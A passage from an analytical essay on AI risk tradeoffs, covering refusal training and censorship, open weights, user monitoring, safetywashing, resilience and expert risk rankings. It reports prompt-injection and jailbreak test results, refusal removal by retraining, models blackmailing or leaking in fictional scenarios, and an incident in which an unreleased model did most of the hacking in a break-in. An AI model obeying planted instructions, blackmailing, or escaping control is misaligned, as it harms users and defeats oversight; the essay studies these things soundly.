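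Neither study could observe an existential catastrophe. Slower recovery over time would show that a society was becoming more fragile, but not how close it was to an irreversible collapse. Evidence about a sudden takeover would have to come mostly from elsewhere, such as tests of whether capable systems hide their aims and whether people can still stop them. A takeover might come even after years of good recovery times, so those times could reassure people only about gradual decline.

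## When reducing one risk raises another

Doctors who use AI to help with diagnoses may want it to explain its conclusions so that they can catch its mistakes. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that this can backfire, because long explanations give busy doctors more to read, and overloaded doctors are more likely to accept whatever the system recommends.

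A cross-effect is the effect that a practice aimed at one kind of risk has on another kind. Information security has a beneficial cross-effect because it hinders both thieves and escaping AI systems. Other practices have harmful cross-effects. A system that follows instructions faithfully also follows a criminal's instructions. Restricting access concentrates power, and monitoring users makes it easier to spy on them. Work presented as safety research may mainly make systems more capable.

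### Systems that do what their users want

An AI agent that understands and follows its instructions is less likely to delete the wrong database, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to break into a company. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) applies this tradeoff to AGI. A misaligned AGI might disempower people while pursuing its own aims, but a reliable one would let its operators dominate everyone else if they chose to. Nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that ignores instructions, so the techniques that make AI controllable also make large-scale misuse possible.

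Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that whether alignment conflicts with preventing misuse depends on whose aims the system follows, since a system aligned with everyone it affects would not help one user harm the rest. But other people can use the same techniques to train a system for their own ends. The inventors of one such technique, in which a model learns from another model's feedback based on written principles, warned that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train.

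If an AI system keeps the aims its developers had when they trained it, a thief cannot easily redirect it, but the developers cannot easily correct it if they made a mistake or change their minds. If it always follows its developers' current wishes, they can correct it, but anyone who takes their place can redirect it.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, provide some evidence on existing models. One test plants an outsider's instructions in text that an agent reads, and checks whether the agent keeps to its user's task. Another measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes when its user asks for it. They ran both on 18 models released in 2024 and 2025, including these five. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

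| Model | Ignores an outsider's instructions | Leaves its user's harmful tasks undone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| o3-mini | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.89 |

GPT-4.1-nano is the best of the 18 models at keeping to its user's task, but it does much of the harm its user asks for. o3-mini does well on both tests, so a developer does not always have to choose between the two kinds of safety. Across all 18 models, the published scores on the two tests have a rank correlation of about −0.24, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Llama-3.1-8B's high score on the second test may be partly due to incompetence, because that test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

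Developers use refusal training to make a model turn down dangerous requests while staying helpful to honest users. These goals can conflict, and attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as coursework or security research. Wang, Han and colleagues tried 50 forbidden requests on 22 models, using tricks that other researchers had published in 2023. Half the models refused every request under one well-known role-playing trick, but no model had a perfect score when averaged across three tricks.

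Layered instructions also help. The developer trains the model to put the developer's rules first, then those of the business that built the product, then the user's request, and to treat text it finds on a web page as information rather than instructions. The model can then serve honest users faithfully without dropping the rules whenever a dishonest user tells it to. But it often has only the user's word about what a task is for, and users can lie, as the operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign did.

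Some harmful projects involve no harmful request. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to steal passwords. The criminal asks a model for a persuasive email, and the model has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Refusing such requests would also deny help to honest marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences at the receiving end, such as email filters and browsers that block malicious sites.

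*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a newer training method that reduces how much help honest users lose to a model's caution. Safe-completion training rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can, instead of either refusing or complying in full. It discourages usable detail more strongly as the possible harm grows, and rewards lawful guidance and safer alternatives. A student who asks about a toxin might learn how it affects the body but not how to make it. The method suits subjects where the danger comes from the details, but it does little about phishing, because every part of a phishing email is harmless by itself.

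### Who decides what a system refuses

Developers can use the same methods to train a model to refuse questions about bombs or questions about a massacre. Refusal training therefore gives power to whoever writes the list of forbidden subjects. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) says that China's internet regulator reportedly requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline. About half concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989.

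Private owners can do this too. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok, and its tone soon changed. The Trump administration has pressed companies to remove instructions about diversity and inclusion.

These cases show that governments and owners want to control what models say, but they are weaker evidence that safety research made that control possible. States censored people long before language models existed, and Chinese developers also filter training data with keyword lists, which don't require advanced alignment research. Still, better alignment techniques probably make censorship more precise and therefore harder to notice.

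Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They recommend competition between models, audits that can verify how a developer has aligned a model, and public education. Publishing the rules on what models must refuse would also help, since users could then object to particular ones. People would still disagree about issues such as hate speech, on which democracies have different laws. Competition helps only if people can switch to another model, which depends on how many organisations have one.

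### Restricted models and open weights

When a developer limits a powerful model to its own staff and a few vetted customers, criminals have fewer chances to misuse it, but the people with access gain an ability that nobody else has. If the model is capable enough, they might use it to take control of a country, either by making it secretly loyal to them or by openly giving it orders.

Publishing the weights has the opposite effects. Anyone with suitable computers can run the model, so the developer cannot cut users off or change the model's answers overnight. The developer also cannot monitor users, ban a criminal or take the model back. As with stolen weights, a criminal can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite work in which very little extra training was enough to do this.

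Openness also makes outside research easier. Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues, and Jose and Stastny all ran their experiments on open models. Some outside research does not need the weights. Wang, Han and colleagues, who are independent researchers, tested all their models without them. But studying a model's internal activity does require the weights, and if only a few companies have them, those companies' staff will do most of that work.

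Open weights can also weaken censorship. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a skilled user may be able to train out a political refusal, much as a criminal might train out a refusal to write malware. This is less effective against filtering of the original training data, which Ball and Hackemann explain has a deeper effect than later refusal training. A model that never saw any account of an event cannot describe it until somebody supplies one.

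How much an openly released model adds to misuse depends on what people can already do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that biological terrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online. In two 2024 studies, people with internet access planned biological attacks about as well without a language model as with one, which supports this argument for older models. However, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 as evidence that newer models help more. Even with a good plan, building a working weapon takes laboratory skill and equipment.

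Staged access is a compromise for models that can find security flaws. The developer first gives the model to people who defend software, then later to the public, perhaps in a limited form. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software and defenders can fix 50 a week. If defenders get the model twelve weeks before attackers do, they can fix 600 flaws in that time, with 400 remaining. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that attackers have no comparable model and that users install the fixes promptly.

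Denying defenders all access to AI tools could backfire, because determined attackers can train their own. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Google finds security problems in open-source software more effectively since adding language models to its testing tools.

Staged access works only if the developer checks who applicants are. It also does not prevent an accident at the developer itself, and an unreleased model did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face break-in. That case does not show how often staged access keeps attackers out or how much it helps defenders.

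Staging also lets the developer choose who can defend themselves first. A large bank will probably get access before a small hospital, and one government before another. Existing law may do little about this. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that the EU's AI Act focuses more on how people use AI systems than on who controls the technology behind them. They want checks and balances between citizens, states, companies and AI systems, but this constitutional idea is still untested.

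A developer could take smaller steps now, such as publishing its criteria for access, letting an outside body hear appeals, and setting a date when each stage ends. It could also let independent researchers study a model's internals under supervision, which would bring some of the benefits of open weights without letting anyone copy the model. The developer would still have a great deal of power, but outsiders could more easily see how it used that power.

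### Watching users

To catch a criminal who splits a project into innocent-looking requests, a monitor has to store conversations and link them to a person. Those records may reveal an honest user's illness, debts or political views. A government can demand the records or a thief can steal them, even if the company collected them to find criminals.

Developers could also give a model more information about its users, such as their search history, so that it can better judge their intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks the principle of least privilege and creates a new way to steal personal data. In Wang, Han and colleagues' first test, some of the outsider's planted instructions told the agent to steal data. Planted instructions of all kinds succeeded in 6% to 69% of valid responses across the 18 models. A successful attack could expose more personal data if the assistant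 held the user's search history.

There is only indirect evidence that governments would use such records against their critics. A state that can tell companies which political questions to refuse could also tell them to report who asks those questions. China's rules on refusals make this easy to imagine, but they are not evidence that it has happened.

Even a monitor that nobody abuses will flag many innocent people, because serious criminals are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning serious harm. A monitor that catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users will flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 innocent ones, so more than 99% of the people flagged will have done nothing wrong.

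A supporter of monitoring could answer that a false alarm may subject an innocent user to only a few minutes of a reviewer's attention, while a missed plan for a pandemic could kill millions of people. This is a good argument for monitoring narrow subjects where the possible harm is enormous. It is much weaker for petty fraud, and it depends on the reviewer doing nothing worse than reading the conversation.

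Developers can make abuse harder by designing the monitor differently. An automatic filter can refuse a request without recording who made it. A company can delete ordinary conversations after a short time, hide users' names from reviewers until they confirm a threat, and require a court order before it gives anything to a government. Each of these measures has a drawback. For example, a company that deletes conversations after a week will miss a criminal who spreads a project over a year.

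Another option is to monitor actions and purchases instead of conversations. A log of the files an agent changes can reveal a mistake or a hijacking, and it usually exposes less of the user's private life. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor favour screening purchases of what is needed to make them. A company that checks orders for dangerous genetic sequences learns about far fewer people than a chatbot company that reads everyone's questions.

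### Capability gains presented as safety

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so its developer can fairly call it safer, but it may also make misuse worse. If the developer paid for the improvement from its safety budget, that money may have increased some kinds of risk. Racing between developers also cancels part of the gain in safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied how often this confusion could arise. They use "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. Their method had three main steps:

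- They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of capability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the tests on a common scale.
- They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This single number, the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation.
- They ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

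A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues call correlations below 0.4 low. For comparison, students' mathematics scores on the two main American college admissions tests correlate at about 0.82. Higher safety scores in this table are better.

| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
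|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. How closely a test tracked capability depended as much on the measure used as on the subject. For example, one common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and another at only 0.20, because the first also rewards correct answers.

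These correlations do not show that any particular research was worthless. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, people benefit, although the improvement might have happened without safety researchers. The correlation in the last row is negative almost by design, because the test counts dangerous knowledge as unsafe and more capable models know more. It still matters for misuse, because a model can improve on half of the safety tests while becoming more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon.

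Later studies have measured models' behavior more than their knowledge, and have found weaker links with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. Claude 4 Sonnet behaved more safely than most models with higher quality ratings.

Wang, Han and colleagues measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. Across 40 models, this correlation weakened to −0.16. Capability's correlation with resisting tricks like the role-playing one was 0.08, and it rose to 0.34 in a larger group. Chance could explain both changes because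 the samples are small.

These results are consistent with Ren and colleagues' view that capability does not reliably bring safety. They also suggest that a developer would find it harder to raise its score on tests of behaviour just by building a bigger model. But a poor scoring rule can still make a test misleading. In one test, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. The main score is the harmonic mean of two numbers, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct and the share of unsafe records that the model finds. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.527 for the share of correct labels and 1 for the share of unsafe records found. Its main score is 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested.

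Ren and colleagues want anyone who publishes a safety test to report its correlation with capability, and they prefer tests designed to measure safety separately from capability. They doubt that guidance on how to use a test will be enough. One bias test included a set of easier questions only for comparison, yet Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a safety measure. Correlations based on only a few models can also mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, which looked like a strong trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02.

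### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor trace many of these conflicts to a disagreement about what AI will become. They expect it to be a "normal technology" that spreads gradually and, like electricity, stays under human control. Others expect a superintelligence that could escape that control. A policy that makes sense if one view is right can be dangerous if the other is.

Nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences or a ban on open weights, might help to contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation would reduce competition, leave many products dependent on the same few models, and keep most safety research inside a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this dependence on a few models to the dependence on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so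 many computers ran it. Making models widely available avoids these problems but, as they acknowledge, could release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

Policymakers might try to settle this by estimating how likely each future is. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' answers can differ by orders of magnitude. They favor policies that people with different values can accept, and that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind the policies prove wrong.

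This leads them to resilience, which means making shocks less likely to cause harm and limiting the harm that does occur. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research, technical expertise in government and transparency from developers;
- preparing defences that are useful whatever AI becomes, such as early warning, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for defenders;
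- spreading control, through competition, open models and a variety of regulators.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. The fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

The argument is strongest against relying on nonproliferation alone. If a country's only protection is that nobody else has a dangerous model, a single theft can remove it. Repaired software and good early warning still help after a theft.

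Resilience may come too late if the first serious failure is irreversible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that once someone releases a sufficiently powerful model that aims to disempower humanity, society will by assumption be unable to constrain it. A country with a free press and secure software might lose almost as quickly as one without them, and, as Sienicki and Sienicki warn, the loss could become permanent before recovery began.

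Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody knows whether such a system is possible, so the true risk could be zero. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations settled the question. They also expect a dangerous system to fail in less important jobs first, after which people would shut it down and redesign it. The Hugging Face break-in weakens that expectation, because staff let the run continue despite an alarm. But the damage was limited and OpenAI later paused some of its work, so the case also shows people correcting a problem before it became a catastrophe.

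Some policies are much harder to reverse than others. A government can close an early-warning office or cut a research grant, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. It can lift a restriction on open models later, which seems to favour restricting first, but the companies that benefit may use their wealth and influence to keep the restriction, and a government that has gained control over AI may not want to give it up. A fixed delay before the release of a powerful model's weights partly avoids both dangers, because it gives testers time to find problems and ends automatically.

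## How to set priorities when risks and practices overlap

A government's safety budget pays for practices, such as audits or stronger information security, and one practice may affect misuse, accidents and structural risk at once. The value of a practice is the sum of all those effects, including the harmful ones. Ranking the risks by expected harm is therefore not enough to decide how to divide a fixed budget.

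Suppose a government expects AI to do 40 units of harm through misuse, 40 through accidents and 20 through structural causes. It can afford one of three measures, which all cost the same:

- A general practice, such as outside testing, removes 10% of the harm from misuse and 10% of the harm from accidents.
- A misuse measure, such as limiting a model to a few vetted customers, removes 25% of the harm from misuse but adds 10% to structural harm because it concentrates power.
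- A structural measure, such as one safety rule for all developers, removes 30% of structural harm.

The table shows each measure's value and what it would be if structural harm were 40 units instead. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Units saved if structural harm is 20 | Units saved if structural harm is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| General practice | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Misuse measure | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
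| Structural measure | 6 | 12 |

When structural harm is 40 units, all three categories are the same size, but the structural measure prevents twice as much harm as the misuse measure. Ranking the categories by size therefore wouldn't help the government choose between measures. The structural measure becomes the best choice once structural harm passes about 27 units, because 30% of 27 is just over 8, the most that any other measure prevents. The government therefore only needs to know whether structural harm is above or below about 27 units.

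In this arithmetic, each harm falls under only one heading. Suppose instead that 10 of the units involve both misuse and an accident, and that the government has included them in both totals of 40. Misuse and accidents then do 70 units of harm together, not 80, so the general practice prevents 7. With structural harm at 20, the misuse measure still prevents 8, which is now more than the general practice does.

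A government that can afford several measures may also choose badly if it works down a ranked list. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that this method fails to reduce risk as much as possible when the measures' effects are correlated. For example, a second testing programme might also save 8 units on its own, but only by finding the same faults as the first. A ranked list would place both programmes above the structural measure, which saves 6. Buying both programmes would save 8 units in total, while buying one of them and the structural measure would save 14. Cox recommends choosing the best combination of measures, as an investor chooses a portfolio, and says that ranking systems in counterterrorism, environmental protection and computer security generally do not do this.

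### What 272 experts ranked

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate risks, not measures to reduce them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets experts correct misunderstandings and gives them less reason to defer to a famous colleague.

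The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from the 24 kinds in Slattery and colleagues' repository, so each kind had between 34 and 163 raters. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

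They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, they put it above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. The table gives the average estimates for six risks and the category each would usually fall under.

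| Risk | Usual category | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Misuse or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Structural or misuse | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | Accident | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | Accident | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

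The other two risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

These figures are a poor guide to where money would do most good. Power centralisation starts higher than competitive dynamics, but mitigations lower it by 7 percentage points, compared with about 10 for competitive dynamics. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on whether risks are ordered by size or by how much mitigations reduce them. The reductions are also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues say that experts may think the larger risks are easier to reduce, may know that work on them has already begun, or may have had more room to lower a high number.

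The experts also did not estimate each measure's cost or how well it would work. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described each mitigation in one short sentence, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The scenario assumes that governments and organisations act, so it leaves out the hardest part of structural risk, which is getting competitors to act together.

Saeri and colleagues admit that their 24 risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Yet they also say, in explaining their methods, that they chose the repository's headings partly because these were meant to exclude one another. Because the risks overlap, nobody should add their probabilities. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about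 85%. If the experts mostly had the same few catastrophes in mind, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

The study's threshold for "catastrophic" is also far below existential. An outcome qualifies if it causes more than 1 million deaths (about one person in 8,000), more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something the researchers treat as comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. An economic crisis could therefore qualify without killing anyone. Extinction would fall into the same top level, so the 12% for dangerous capabilities is not the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction.

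By contrast, Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have set the threshold at 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity. The tournaments' probability estimates range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The higher threshold explains part of the gap. Who was asked may also explain part of it, because specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

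*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that ranking risks by broad levels of severity can reverse their true order and hide very large differences between them. Saeri and colleagues rank risks by their average level on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 1,000 people, which counts as "severe" and scores 4. Another is equally likely to do negligible harm, which scores 1, or to kill just over a million people, which scores 5. The second risk averages 3, so it ranks lower, although it would kill about 500 times as many people on average.

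The study is best read as a record of what concerned specialists thought in late 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and about 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America. The estimates for the top five risks are also too uncertain for their order to mean much. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% chose the most common one, weapons and cyberattacks.

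### Ranking measures instead of risks

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing which measures to fund. The researchers asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful discrimination, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each measure listed, the table shows the lowest and highest levels of expert agreement across the four risks.

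| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70% | 86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Having outsiders review how a company tests its models | 63% | 83% |
| Having outsiders audit models before release | 62% | 87% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

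Most of these experts expected the same few measures to help against very different harms. The measures on which agreement varies least from risk to risk may be the most general. Agreement about protecting whistleblowers varies by only 9 percentage points, compared with 33 for filtering.

However, the percentages show how many experts agreed that a measure would help, not how much harm it would prevent. A measure that everyone expects to help a little would score higher than one that half the experts expect to prevent most of the harm. The percentages also do not show whether experts who disagreed thought a measure was useless or harmful. Uuk and colleagues assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it, which is a generous assumption for most countries. They asked whether measures were technically feasible but did not compare their costs.

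Policy documents give some of these measures much more attention than others. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorted the measures recommended in 13 documents. Testing and auditing appeared in 12 of them and made up 15% of the measures, while whistleblower reporting and protection made up less than 1%. The paper notes that a rarely mentioned measure isn't necessarily unimportant or rarely used. But about two-thirds or more of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues expected whistleblower protection to help with each of the four risks, so it would be worth finding out whether companies and governments neglect it.

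### Existential risk, present harms or shared measures

People can agree on every number in a budget and still spend it differently because they disagree about which harms should count most. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe two views, one that stresses a future loss of control over AI and one that stresses the harms AI already causes. These views often appear as rivals in public debate, but people can hold both.

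Nick Bostrom is the best-known advocate of putting existential risk first. He argues that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, so even a small reduction in its probability is very valuable. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. This position is more modest, because someone could hold it and still want most AI spending to go toward reducing present harms.

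To apply Bostrom's argument to the budget example, suppose extinction counts as a loss of 10 million units. Lowering its probability by one in a million would then be worth 10 units, more than any of the three measures saves when structural harm is 20. The argument has some force even without counting future generations, because the same reduction would save 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, on average.

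Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in existential risk, or always tell whether a safety practice raises or lowers that risk. Restricting access to a model might keep it from a terrorist while helping a small group seize permanent power. Anyone who puts existential risk first must therefore assume both that the stakes are enormous and that people can identify practices that help. The second assumption is easier to defend if the risk is large. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. If that is roughly right, a useful practice might lower the risk by far more than one in a million, though the survey is not evidence that such a practice exists.

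Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, prominent critics of claims about AI, argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 for concentrating on the harm AI already does. The editors of *Nature* took a similar view that year, complaining that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay in reply). A British House of Lords committee also prioritizes nearer dangers, including cyberattacks, terrorist content and child sexual exploitation, but accepts that nobody can rule out a catastrophe.

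The argument about priorities rests on justice as well as certainty. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which also reports the committee's view, objects that wealthy groups in richer countries decide for everyone else which risk matters most. It argues that the fear of extinction can attract investment to the digital economy while people in poorer countries bear the costs. Saeri and colleagues' experts saw a similar imbalance, judging AI users and the public most vulnerable to most of the 24 risks but giving developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing them.

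Anyone who puts present harms first on these grounds must assume either that people suffering now have a stronger claim than a larger number who might suffer later, or that the chance of an existential catastrophe is very small. They must also assume that work on severe harms can wait. Even when a harm is certain, as with voice-cloning scams, a particular programme to prevent it may do nothing. The argument from justice also applies to extinction, which would kill people in poor countries who had no say in building the technology.

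Uuk and colleagues put shared measures first by building their priority list from measures that experts rated well across all four risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for joint work on problems that AI ethics and AI safety share, though they warn that merging the two communities could lead each to lose its independent ideas. In arguing for resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor also favour measures that help whichever view of AI proves right.

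Like Kasirzadeh's accumulative view, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives a reason to expect overlap, because it links the social and political harms of existing AI to existential risk. It leaves estimates of how likely those links are to later work. The links could be real but too weak to make reducing present harms one of the best ways to prevent extinction.

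Supporters of shared measures must assume that they do enough on the worst pathways and leave little harm behind. In the budget example, the general practice ties for first when structural harm is 20 but falls well behind when it is 40. A government that always chose the broadest measure would keep buying testing and might never fund the structural measure. It might also neglect a narrow measure, such as screening orders for dangerous genetic sequences, that does nothing about discrimination but could prevent a pandemic.

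Evidence might settle some of these disagreements. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. They found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

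Progress on those questions could change how much someone spends on existential risk, but it would not settle how to weigh a living person against a future one, or a poor community's claim against everyone's safety. The podcast is also a narrow source, because its guests mostly discuss science and technology. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the language models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had not stated.

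### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics such as Hanna and Bender say that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with another 4,800 Americans.

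In each experiment, some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how much they would matter. If reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about them should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

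The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The table shows how the headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

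| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How likely they are | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How much they would matter | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
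| How much they would matter | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Five of the six changes go against the distraction claim, and the only one that is clearly statistically significant is an increase. The sixth, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly misses significance. It might have been a real effect, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

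This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since participants answered after reading one set of headlines. Participants could also give every risk a 9 out of 10, so the study did not test how people choose between risks, as a regulator with only one free inspector must.

The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments to argue that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. The experiments can't support a conclusion that broad. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads them more narrowly, as evidence against distraction in individuals that doesn't settle whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and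 colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### Money, staff and official attention

The evidence about institutions is scattered, but some of it comes from grants to groups that work on present harms, before and after extinction became a major news story in spring 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over what period.

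These grants are evidence against a sudden loss of money, but two organisations are too few to represent a whole field. The foundation may have begun planning the 2023 grants before the news coverage, and nobody knows what it would have given without that coverage. The effect could also differ between funders. A civil rights foundation has little reason to move its money to extinction research, while a government science agency might pay for both from the same budget.

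Government agendas differ in how much weight they give to existential risk and wider social harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks concerned subjects related to existential risk, and one concerned democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle the wider social harms. An American executive order issued days earlier covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as severe risks. A summit may favour global dangers because countries have to discuss those together, so its agenda does not show what each government does at home.

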